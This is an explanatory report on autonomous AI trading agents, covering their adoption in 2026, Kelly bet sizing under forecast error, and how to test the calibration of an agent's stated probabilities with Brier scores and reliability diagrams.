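# Autonomous AI Systems in Financial Trading: Testing Their Uncertainty Estimates and Controlling What They Spend

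## What an AI trading agent does and why its confidence matters

An AI trading agent is a program that uses an AI model to read market information, choose orders and send them without a person approving each one. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset, either at the best available price (a market order) or only at a specified price or better (a limit order). Computers have sent orders for decades, but newer agents often use a large language model to choose them. A large language model is a system trained on text that takes its instructions in plain English.

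One person can now build such an agent in a week. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a computational hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded describes building one with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The platform reads news feeds, web searches, Reddit and Twitter. A language model estimates how likely an event is and judges whether the market has mispriced it, a formula sets the size of the bet, and other code sends the order to an exchange. The platform runs around the clock without supervision. Nearly everything it does with money depends on the model's probability estimate.

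### One trade, from news to exit

Suppose such an agent has $3,000 to trade on a prediction market, an exchange where a contract pays $1 if a named event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract on an interest-rate cut next month trades at 40 cents, so the implied chance of a cut is roughly 40%.

The agent first collects data such as prices, headlines and social media posts. Some of this data may be late or false, and someone may have planted it to make agents react. The model then uses the data to forecast a probability, such as 50%. That figure looks the same whether it rests on a thousand similar cases or one news article.

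The agent then decides whether to trade. The gap between its 50% estimate and the 40-cent price is its apparent edge, 10 cents a contract. Its real edge is the gap between the price and the true probability, which nobody observes. The price is also an estimate, made by people and programs with money at stake, and some of them may have better information than the model. A large apparent edge can therefore come from a mispriced contract or a mistaken forecast. There is also a selection effect. The agent bets only where it disagrees with the market, and its errors are concentrated there, so a model whose forecasts are sound on average can still be overconfident on the bets it makes.

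The size of the bet depends on the forecast. The hydrologist's platform uses the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth if the probability is correct. For a contract of this kind, the share is (probability − price) / (1 − price). Here that is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or one sixth, so the platform stakes $500 of the $3,000. It would stake nothing if the forecast were 40%, and $250 if it were 45%, so a forecast of 50% when the correct figure is 45% doubles the bet.

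The agent now sends a limit order for 1,190 contracts at 42 cents or better. At this step, the model may pick the wrong contract, get the quantity wrong or misunderstand what its owner asked for. These errors have little to do with forecasting. The US retail broker Robinhood (2026), which opened its platform to customers' own agents in May, warns in its disclosures that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information.

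The fill is the part of the order that the market executes. If sellers offer only 400 contracts at 40 cents and another 400 at 42, the agent gets 800 contracts for $328 and the rest of its order waits. It now has a position, a holding whose value moves with the market. It can exit by selling early or waiting for the event. If a week later the price drops to 30 cents, the position is worth $240, and the model has to forecast again and judge whether it missed some news or the drop is noise. There may also be few buyers at 30 cents.

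If the bank cuts rates, the agent gains $472; if not, it loses $328. Ignoring fees, the trade earns $72 on average if the true probability of a cut is 50%, loses $8 if it is 40%, and loses $88 if it is 30%. The software and the order are the same in all three cases. You can't tell from the outcome of this one trade which case it was, since a cut may or may not happen at any of these probabilities.

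So far the agent can lose only its stake. With leverage, which means trading with borrowed money, it can lose more. If an agent uses $1,000 of its own and $4,000 borrowed to hold a $5,000 position, a 10% fall in the price costs it half its own money. Before the loss reaches $1,000, the broker or exchange will usually liquidate the position, which means closing it by force at whatever price it can get. Even if the agent's forecast comes true the following week, the agent gains nothing because it no longer holds the position.

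People often judge trading systems by their drawdowns and backtests. A drawdown is the fall from an account's highest value to a later low. An account that falls from $3,600 to $2,700 has a drawdown of 25%, and then needs a gain of 33% to recover. A backtest runs a strategy on historical data to see how it would have done. Robinhood's launch announcement gives the example of a trader who backtests a strategy of buying oversold stocks and then lets the agent run it with real money. It is hard to determine how much a backtest can prove when the model was trained on text about the period being tested.

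### Three kinds of program, four degrees of autonomy

Trading programs differ in how they forecast. A fixed-rule algorithm may not forecast at all. For example, it might sell when a price falls 5% below the purchase price because a person wrote that rule. Anyone can read the rule and work out in advance what the program will do, so the uncertainty is about whether the rule is a good one.

A trading model learns a rule from past data and outputs a number, such as an expected return for tomorrow. Few people can work out the rule from its parameters. But the model usually gives the same output for the same input, and its developers can run it on data from thousands of past days and measure its errors.

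A language-model agent reads text, plans, calls tools and writes its conclusions in words. Its answer can change with the phrasing of the question or from one run to the next. When it writes that it is 80% confident, that figure is generated text like the rest of its answer, so it has to be tested against what later happens. Real systems mix the three. In the hydrologist's platform, a language model supplies the probability and a fixed formula sets the position size. Mixing them helps with safety because ordinary code placed between the model and the market can block an order however confident the model was.

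A trading program's degree of autonomy does not depend on what kind of program it is. The least autonomous programs give advice and leave the rest to a person. Others propose specific orders and wait for approval. More autonomous programs act by themselves within limits that a person has set, and the most autonomous also choose and change their own strategies. A program is an AI trading agent, as defined above, only if it acts without approval of each order.

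A single product can cover most of this range. In its September announcement of an agent built into its app, Robinhood (2026) describes a setting that requires the customer to approve each trade by hand. The setting is on by default, and a customer who switches it off no longer approves any orders. The announcement also describes planned standing instructions, called Loops, that would run a strategy overnight. The May launch already allowed agents to define strategies from a customer's goals.

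Banks have arrangements that fit the scale less neatly. *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*, a Reuters report by Anand and Bautzer, describes agents at UBS that send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day. Once an adviser and client have agreed on a trade, agents can execute it and complete the transfers. The agents handle the first and last steps of the loop, while people decide whether to trade.

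The more autonomy a program has, the more it matters that its confidence is accurate. When a program that only gives advice is badly overconfident, it misleads a person who can still check the advice. An agent that trades within set limits can lose as much as those limits allow because of the same error. If the agent also changes its own strategy, its confidence is harder to judge, because its past forecasts may come from a strategy it no longer follows.

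### Calibrated and useless

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so nobody can check it on a single one. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster safe to bet on. A forecaster that always states the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it gives every event the same probability.

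If 50 contracts trade at 10 cents and 5 of those events happen, and another 50 trade at 50 cents and 25 of those happen, then 30 of the 100 events happen. A forecaster that answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives the more likely events the same probability as the less likely ones.

A trading agent could lose money using this forecaster even though a calibration chart would show nothing wrong with it. The market prices are all correct, so the true edge is zero on every contract. But the agent would calculate an edge of 20 cents on each one, because the 10-cent contracts look too cheap and the 50-cent ones too expensive, and it would pay trading costs a hundred times. The bet sizes would do more harm. The Kelly formula calls for betting 22% of the agent's wealth on each 10-cent contract, and over a long run of successive bets like this, that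 wealth would shrink by about 11% per bet.

A trader therefore needs information that the price does not already contain, and calibration on the particular bets the agent chooses to make. Many people trade on scores for which nobody has established either. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, describes a 19-year-old investor, Dean Ahrens, whose agent searches options data for large, aggressive trades, scores them, and buys when it finds a "high-confidence trade" that also passes a list of criteria. His account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, and one trade returned over 500%. The score may well be informative, but it can be treated as a probability only after someone has counted how often trades with that score made money, and a few months of trading with one very large win provide little data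 for that count.

A probability also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times might give heads a 50% probability, and someone who has never heard of a company might give the same probability that it will beat its profit forecast. The first estimate reflects chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), and more study will not improve it. The second reflects ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), and a few hours with the company's accounts might move it to 20% or 80%. An agent that trades without this information may be betting against someone who has read the accounts, which is often a reason to gather more information or leave the trade alone. Chance gives the other side no such advantage, but the agent still needs to keep its bets small enough to survive bad luck.

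### Who uses these agents in late 2026

Retail customers have been the first to adopt trading agents. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to outside data and services. At first, the agents could trade only shares. By early July, Robinhood had more than 70,000 agentic accounts, according to The Information, and 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, it reported more than 150,000 agentic accounts, equal to about 0.5% of its customer count.

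Agentic accounts hold an even smaller share of the platform's money. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on Robinhood's third-quarter earnings call in October that they held over $250 million, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The whole platform held nearly $400 billion, so agents had access to roughly 0.06% of it. That averages about $1,700 for each of 150,000 agentic accounts, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September.

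Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, writes that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. This figure is widely repeated, but Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and looking up a price counts as using a tool. That is about 200 uses per account per day, which would be a surprisingly high number of trades for accounts of this size. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in the summer that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, and that others were pitting agents against each other or against themselves.

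Other brokers are also starting to let users connect agents. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among them, and the Hindustan Times story adds Webull and Moomoo. Moomoo's US chief executive estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. That is far more than Robinhood's asset figures would suggest, though it is a forecast from someone selling the product.

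The reported shares are higher in crypto and prediction markets, but the evidence is weaker. The hydrologist's commentary repeats reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket are bots, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. A bot can be a fixed-rule program with no AI model, and the number of wallets is weak evidence of how much money they move.

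The figure usually cited for institutions is that 52% of finance firms use agentic AI, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Private Banker International describes these firms as "experimenting" with agentic AI, while CNA, reporting a speech by the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden, describes them as "already using" it. Younger technology firms weigh heavily in the result, since respondents included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, according to FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases*. The survey also predates the retail launches, as its fieldwork ended in January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland. The figure covers agents used for any purpose, not just trading. In the same speech, in which she mostly warned about gaps in regulation,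 Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks.

Professional traders do not expect that to change soon. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) reported that they expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. But Michael Roberts, who runs corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, told Bloomberg Television that banks may let agents execute trades within two years, according to Al Bayan's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتداولون في السندات قريباً*. He still wants humans kept in the decision loop. So in late 2026 the people giving agents the most freedom to trade are mostly individuals with small accounts, who have no risk department to check the agent's forecasts.

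### Three questions for a deployer

Anyone who deploys an agent, whether a bank or a customer with $1,700, has to be able to answer three questions. The first is whether the agent's confidence is right. On the trades it actually makes, its predictions should come true as often as it says they will, and its probabilities should add information that the market price doesn't already contain.

An agent's confidence will sometimes be wrong, and the loss then depends on the size of the position, the leverage, and whether anything outside the model can stop the next order. Robinhood acknowledges in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

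Robinhood's terms for outside agents put all of the risk on the customer, and the company states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit those agents. Roberts reports that, for the agents it now hosts in its own app, Robinhood considers a customer who acts on an agent's suggestion to be in much the same situation as one who asked the internet or a friend. Roberts adds that it remains unclear who would be legally liable for losses.

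## Choosing the uncertainty estimate each decision needs

A trading agent often uses one confidence figure to decide which trades to take, how much to stake, where to cut a loss and when to ask a person. The same figure can be good enough for one of these decisions and ruinous for another. Picking the best few trades from a list only requires the figure to rank them correctly, but sizing a stake requires the right probability, and setting a loss limit requires a good estimate of rare, large losses.

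### Ranking trades and sizing them

Suppose an agent looks at ten contracts, all priced at 50 cents, and buys the three it is most confident about. It estimates their probabilities of paying out at 95%, 90% and 85%, when the true figures are 60%, 57% and 54%. If the other seven are less likely to pay out, the agent has picked the right three, and correcting its overconfidence wouldn't change its choice. But if it sizes its bets with the Kelly formula, it stakes 90% of its wealth on the first contract when the correct stake is 20%.

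A correct ranking of confidence is enough only when the candidate trades have similar prices and payoffs, and when there is some other reason to think they are worth making. Suppose an agent gives 90% to a contract priced at 75 cents and 60% to one priced at 50 cents, and each pays $1 if its event happens. The first appears to have the larger edge (15 cents against 10). But if events the agent rates at 90% happen 78% of the time, and events it rates at 60% happen 57% of the time, the real edges are 3 cents and 7 cents, so the second trade is better even though the agent ranked the events correctly. A rule like "trade whenever confidence exceeds 70%" also needs accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking.

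Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, tested this distinction on share trades. They gave nine open-weight language models (whose parameters anyone can download) news headlines about Nasdaq-100 companies. Each model predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall and stated its confidence. The researchers fitted every adjustable part of their trading systems on 2021 data, then simulated trading through 2022 and 2023.

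In tests of selection with two of the models, the probabilities they assigned internally to the words "up" and "down" implied about 97% confidence, but their predictions were right only about half the time. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that pulls every confidence towards 50%, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 47 percentage points to 3 or 4. Because it doesn't change the order of the predictions, it had no effect on a rule that trades the most confident 10%. The ranking was also of little use, since trading only above a confidence threshold gave no reliable improvement in any of 18 set-ups. The models were right 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, below the 53.8% base rate.

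Each sizing system used a map to convert stated confidence into a probability and a scale to convert that probability into a position. One map left the stated confidence unchanged, and the other replaced it with how often predictions at that confidence had come true. The researchers chose each scale so that the portfolio's volatility (the typical size of its swings) would be 5% a year on the 2021 data. They then tried each map with each scale.

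Position-sizing scales did not transfer between raw and corrected confidence. In the test years, raw confidence with its own scale produced volatility of 9.8%, and switching to corrected confidence on that same scale cut it to 3.3%. Corrected confidence with its own scale produced 8.4%, and raw confidence on that scale produced 11.8%. An engineer who improves an agent's calibration without changing the sizing code can therefore cut its risk by two thirds unintentionally, and switching to a more confident model can raise it. Using each type of confidence with its own scale didn't bring risk to the target either. The worst raw system, built on Qwen2.5-7B, ran at up to 2.8 times its intended risk.

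Replacing the raw map and its scale with the corrected map and its own scale raised the combined portfolio's annual return, after a penalty for volatility, by 9.2 percentage points. I would put less weight on this number than on the mismatch.

When a controller readjusted position sizes about once a month to hold volatility near the target, the gain fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also refitted the system after scrambling the records of which predictions had been right. More than half of the gain remained, and that part cannot have come from information in the confidence scores.

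For shares, knowing the correct probability that a trade will gain is not enough to set its size. A trade with a 60% chance of gaining 1% and a 40% chance of losing 2% loses 0.2% on average. Singh and Rezaeimanesh derive the ideal size as proportional to the expected return divided by its variance, so an agent that sizes trades by confidence alone takes on more risk when volatility rises. A contract with a fixed payout is simpler, because the probability and the price determine both the expected return and its variance.

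### The Kelly stake and its sensitivity to error

Take a contract that costs q dollars and pays $1 with probability p. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth buys f/q contracts for each dollar it owns. If the event happens, each dollar becomes 1 − f + f/q, which equals 1 + f(1 − q)/q. If not, each dollar becomes 1 − f. Wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, so long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of these two results:

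g(f) = p · ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the derivative is zero, which gives p(1 − q)/(q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly fraction:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

The formula assumes p is the true probability, but an agent has only its own estimate. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.55 and the agent states 0.65. The correct stake is 10% of wealth, and at that stake wealth grows by about 0.50% per bet in log terms. The agent stakes 30%, and its wealth shrinks by about 1.6% per bet. After 100 bets with 55 wins, the correct stake turns $1,000 into about $1,650, and the agent's turns it into about $198.

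Every one of these bets favors the agent, returning $1.10 on average for each dollar staked, but the agent loses money over time because it stakes too much. A win multiplies its wealth by 1.3 and a loss by 0.7, so one of each leaves it with 91% of what it had. For bets near even odds, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates growth as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is the stake and δ is the true edge. The first term grows in proportion to the stake and the second with its square, so growth peaks at a stake of 2δ and falls back to zero at 4δ. An agent that stakes twice its estimated edge therefore gets no growth if that estimate is double the true edge. The agent in the example overestimates its edge by a factor of three, so its wealth shrinks.

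### What a fractional stake protects and what it costs

Staking too little does far less damage. If the same agent stakes a quarter of the formula's amount, 7.5% of its wealth, that wealth grows by about 0.47% per bet, almost as much as with the correct stake. Staking a fraction of the formula's amount is called fractional Kelly. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, reports that most implementations use it because the full formula is sensitive to estimation error. Under the approximation above, a quarter-Kelly agent's wealth keeps growing unless the agent overestimates its edge more than eightfold.

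When the probability is right, half Kelly earns only about 75% of the maximum growth rate and quarter Kelly about 44%. An agent with no edge still loses money with a fractional stake. If the true probability in the example were 0.50, the 7.5% stake would lose about 0.3% per bet, compared with 4.7% for the 30% stake.

A deployer can calculate what fraction of the Kelly stake to bet, although people often treat the choice as a matter of temperament. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that betting a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on an estimate shrunk to allow for its noise. The fraction is s²/(s² + τ²), where s² measures how much real edges vary and τ² measures the error in estimating them, so it is one half when the two are equal. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* found that shrunken stakes improved on raw Kelly in simulations and on tennis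 betting data. A deployer can estimate the error from an agent's record, but has little basis for betting a large fraction if the agent has no record.

Smaller stakes also protect against bad luck, even when the probabilities are exactly right. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, starting from $1,000 and repeated 1,000 times. Full Kelly ended with a median of $17,269 and half Kelly with $8,043. But full Kelly lost at least half the starting money in 8.4% of runs, compared with 1% for half Kelly, and full Kelly's worst run ended with $18. In a second set of 2,000 runs, quarter Kelly never lost half the money, but only 5% of its runs grew more than tenfold, compared with 59% for full Kelly.

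### Why a calibrated forecaster can lose to the price

A sensible stake still earns nothing if the price is better informed than the agent. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, split a trader's expected profit into parts that show why. In the simplest version, an agent with forecast p buys 2(p − q) contracts at price q, and a negative number means betting against the event. If the true probability is t, its expected profit before costs is 2(p − q)(t − q), which can be rewritten as:

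[(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the score gap, which is positive when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. The last term is the divergence, which grows with the distance between forecast and price. The trader then has to subtract the liquidity loss, the extra cost the buyer pays because a large order raises the price. Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any proper scoring rule (a score that rewards forecasters for stating their true belief), where each scoring rule has its own staking rule.

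If the price already reflects everything the agent has found out, and more, so that t equals q, the score gap is −(p − q)² and the divergence is +(p − q)². These cancel, but the agent still pays the costs. The calibrated forecaster who answered "30%" to every question was in this position.

Something close to this happened to GPT-5.4 when Gu and colleagues simulated trades on archived forecasts for Kalshi and Polymarket events. It lost 65.0% of the money staked through its score gap and gained back 64.8% through divergence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one of its prompts, was more accurate than the market and earned 11.7% from the score gap and 27.2% from divergence. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still made 16.8%, which is possible because a forecast can be too extreme and still be on the right side of the price. In the Kelly example, the forecast of 0.65 is further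 from the true probability of 0.55 than the price of 0.50 is, but it is still right that the price is too low.

Calibration was a poor predictor of profit in the same study. Seven models whose stated probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points lost 8.6% of the money staked, while three models that were off by 8.2 points lost 7.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were off by similar amounts, 1.1 and 1.3 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 gained 17.5% while GPT-5.2 lost 4.4%. The models forecast different sets of markets and the error margins are wide, so they can't be ranked closely from these figures. The simulations also assumed that orders do not move prices. In a live trial, an agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days, an 80% return, but the return falls to 24% without its three best and three worst trades.

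Full Kelly did badly in the simulations, losing everything for many models, but this is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because the paper's appendix gives the wrong formula for bets against an event. It uses |p − q|/(1 − q) for bets on both sides, but the correct stake for a bet against an event is (q − p)/q. With a price (q) of 95 cents and a forecast (p) of 85%, the appendix's formula stakes twice the agent's wealth, when the correct stake is about 10.5% of it.

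A trader needs a forecast whose errors differ from the market's. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that, other things being equal, a trader's profits rise as its forecast errors become less correlated with those of the market price.

### The same forecasts under different trading rules

Two agents with nearly identical forecasts can earn very different returns. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets of up to $100. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none beat the market's Brier score. Their returns ranged from −18% for Claude Opus 4.8 to +10% for Grok. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and tended to stake more when it was less confident, while Grok nearly always backed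 the favourite. Grok's profit is little evidence of skill, because betting $100 on the favourite in every match also returned about 10%, in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied.

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the trading rule. They replayed archived decisions from their own Polymarket trading agent under five rules, keeping the markets, prices and forecast probabilities the same.

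| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the edge exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass checks for stale data, low confidence, thin markets and excessive exposure | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with quarter-Kelly stakes and caps | 42 | +15.9% |

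The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that answering "50%" every time would have scored. The agent was often most wrong where its apparent edge was largest, so staking in proportion to the edge put the most money on the worst forecasts. Wang and colleagues credit the filters for the improvement, but trading with the filters alone still lost money, and the rest of the improvement came from sizing. Kelly sizing divides the edge by 1 − q, so for the same edge it stakes more on expensive contracts, which usually pay, than on cheap ones. This and the caps may each explain part of the difference.

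The positive result is fragile because it rests on 42 trades from the researchers' own system, some of them still open and valued at market prices. The 95% interval of +3.8% to +30.0% assumes the trades are independent, but several could depend on the same news. Even a quarter of the Kelly stake can be large when the agent's probability is wrong. In one archived case, the agent gave an 82% probability to a contract priced at 34.6 cents, and a quarter of the Kelly stake came to 18% of its wealth.

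### Loss limits and requests for help

A stop-loss is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. To place one well, an agent needs to know how far the price might fall in an ordinary week and in a very bad one. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, tested TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts time series, on US shares. The model gives a level that the price should end below only 5% of the time. For S&P 500 shares kept out of the training data, prices ended below it 41% of the time, and 44% after Cheung had trained the model further on share prices. An agent that put its stops at that level would sell at least four positions in ten, rather than the one in 20 it expected.

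An error this large is easy to find, but smaller errors in the tails, the rare outcomes at either end of a forecast, can pass the usual tests. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecast can be calibrated overall but wrong about extremes. It builds on an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can reliably tell the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. The paper proposes checking both how often outcomes pass a high threshold and how far past it they go. For example, two agents may both correctly predict that they will lose more than $300 on one day in 100, while the average loss on those days is $350 for one and $3,000 for the other.

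Such days come two or three times a year, so a new agent's record contains almost none of them. A stop-loss doesn't guarantee a price either. If a share closes at $50 and opens the next morning at $40, a stop at $48 sells at around $40. Until there is enough evidence about the tails, position size has to limit the loss.

Deciding whether to hand a case to a person requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong in that case and how much the mistake would cost. The probability of the event is not enough, because a reviewer is likely to help when a forecast of 60% reflects missing information but not when it reflects randomness in the event itself. An agent that sends a reviewer ten cases a day only has to rank cases correctly by the expected cost of an error, but one that escalates every case where that cost exceeds $50 has to estimate it accurately.

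| Decision | Estimate needed | Harm if it is wrong | Property to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade or not | Edge after costs, in the right order across candidates | The agent trades against correct prices and pays costs each time | Discrimination, and whether the forecast adds information to the price |
| Size | Probability of payout; for shares, expected return and variance | Wealth shrinks even when the edge is real | Calibration on the trades the agent chooses, and actual against intended risk after every model change |
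| Stop | Range of losses over the holding period, including the size of extreme ones | Stops sell on routine price moves, or losses run far past the limit | Frequency and severity of losses in the tail |
| Escalate | Chance that this decision is wrong, and the money at stake | Costly errors go through unseen, or reviewers drown in harmless cases | Whether errors are concentrated in the cases the agent hands over |

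## Testing whether stated probabilities and ranges come true

Testing an agent's calibration means comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes, because its code and the reasons it gives for a trade don't show how well calibrated it is. The tester freezes the agent, records each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, scores the forecasts, compares the scores with those of simple baselines, and works out how much of the difference could be luck. The order matters because a tester who picks the score or the end date after seeing the results can usually find a version of the test that the agent passes.

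### Freezing the agent and recording its forecasts

The tester has to keep the prompt fixed as well as the model, because a language model's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and state their confidence on several scales. On the usual 0 to 100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. On a 0 to 20 scale, every model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If an engineer rewrites the part of the prompt that asks for confidence, the test therefore has to start over with new forecasts. It also has to start over after a switch to a new model version or data source.

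Each entry in the record needs the time, the exact question, the rule for settling it, the market price at that time and the stated probability or range. The record should also include trades the agent considered but declined, because a tester needs them to measure how much the agent's errors are concentrated in the trades it makes.

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) specifies a test in which a model makes forecasts for each share at 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30 New York time. Each time, the model gives the probability that the price will be higher at 15:55, and a range that should contain the return with 80% probability. It receives only prices, headlines and derived figures with timestamps up to the moment of the forecast. This restriction prevents a common error in which a table of daily data gives a model the day's high or closing price when it is making a morning forecast. The test also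 defines the final price in advance, so nobody can choose a more convenient one later. It is the last mid-price (halfway between a high and a low price) in the 30 seconds before 15:55. The restriction can't remove what a model learned about the period in training, so live forecasts are safer evidence than historical ones.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an agent forecasts ten contracts:

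| Stated probability | Contracts | Events that happened | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 |

The squared errors add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Answering "50%" ten times would have scored 0.25.

An agent can't improve its expected score by stating something other than its true belief. If the true probability is t and the agent states p, the expected score is:

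t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

The last term doesn't depend on the agent, and (p − t)² is smallest when p equals t. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. The share of correct up-or-down calls gives no incentive to do this, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

The score also splits into parts that separate calibration from discrimination:

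Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. In the example, the gap is 20 percentage points for half of the forecasts and 10 for the other half, which gives 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.025. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Four of the ten events happened, and both groups' frequencies are 20 points from 40%, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before.

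The forecaster from earlier that answered "30%" to all 100 questions has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.21. The market prices it bet against have a Brier score of 0.17.

A Brier score means little without a baseline, since some events are harder to forecast than others. FinBench uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the agent's Brier score divided by the baseline's. Its baselines are a coin flip, the share of recent days on which the price rose, and a rule based on the last half hour's price move. On a prediction market, the most important baseline is the market price. The agent in the table has a skill of 10% against a coin flip. But if the first five contracts cost 60 cents each and the other five cost 20 cents each, the prices, read as probabilities, have a Brier score of 0.20, and the agent's skill against them is −12.5%.

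The other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gives an event probability p and makes a full Kelly bet at price q, its wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Before costs, the average log growth of its wealth therefore equals the price's average logarithmic score minus the agent's. An agent that gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and if it made a full Kelly bet, it also loses all its wealth.

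### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. The agent in the table has one point at 80% stated and 60% observed, and another at 30% stated and 20% observed. Both points are below the diagonal because the agent overestimates the probabilities.

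The diagram is easy to draw for an agent that states only two different probabilities. But if every forecast is different, each observed frequency comes from a single outcome and must be 0% or 100%. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the Brier score then splits trivially, with miscalibration equal to the whole score and discrimination equal to the uncertainty. Testers therefore group similar forecasts into bins, such as 50% to 60%.

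Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The agent in the table has an ECE of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how forecasts are grouped into bins. As *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose an agent gives 100 events a 52% chance each, and 62 happen. It gives another 100 events a 58% chance each, and 48 happen. A single bin from 50% to 60% has an average forecast of 55% and an observed frequency of 55%, so the ECE is zero. If the 52% and 58% forecasts are in separate bins, the ECE is 10 percentage points.

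Small bins can also show calibration error where none exists. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes ten forecasts of 50%, the share of events that happen will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average. With 1,000 forecasts, the average difference is 1.3 points. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the bias in a squared version of ECE becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. Language models make the problem worse by repeating a few numbers, which leaves many bins almost empty. For such a model, it is simpler to give each common number its own bin and report how many forecasts that bin holds.

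Adding one bin can change even a careful diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted a summer of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different pictures. Their alternative chooses the bins from the data, assuming that events with higher stated probabilities don't happen less often. For example, forecasts of 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% might have outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, respectively. The 40% event happened and the 50% event didn't, so the method merges those two into a bin with a frequency of 50%. The other outcomes are already in order, so the final frequencies are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

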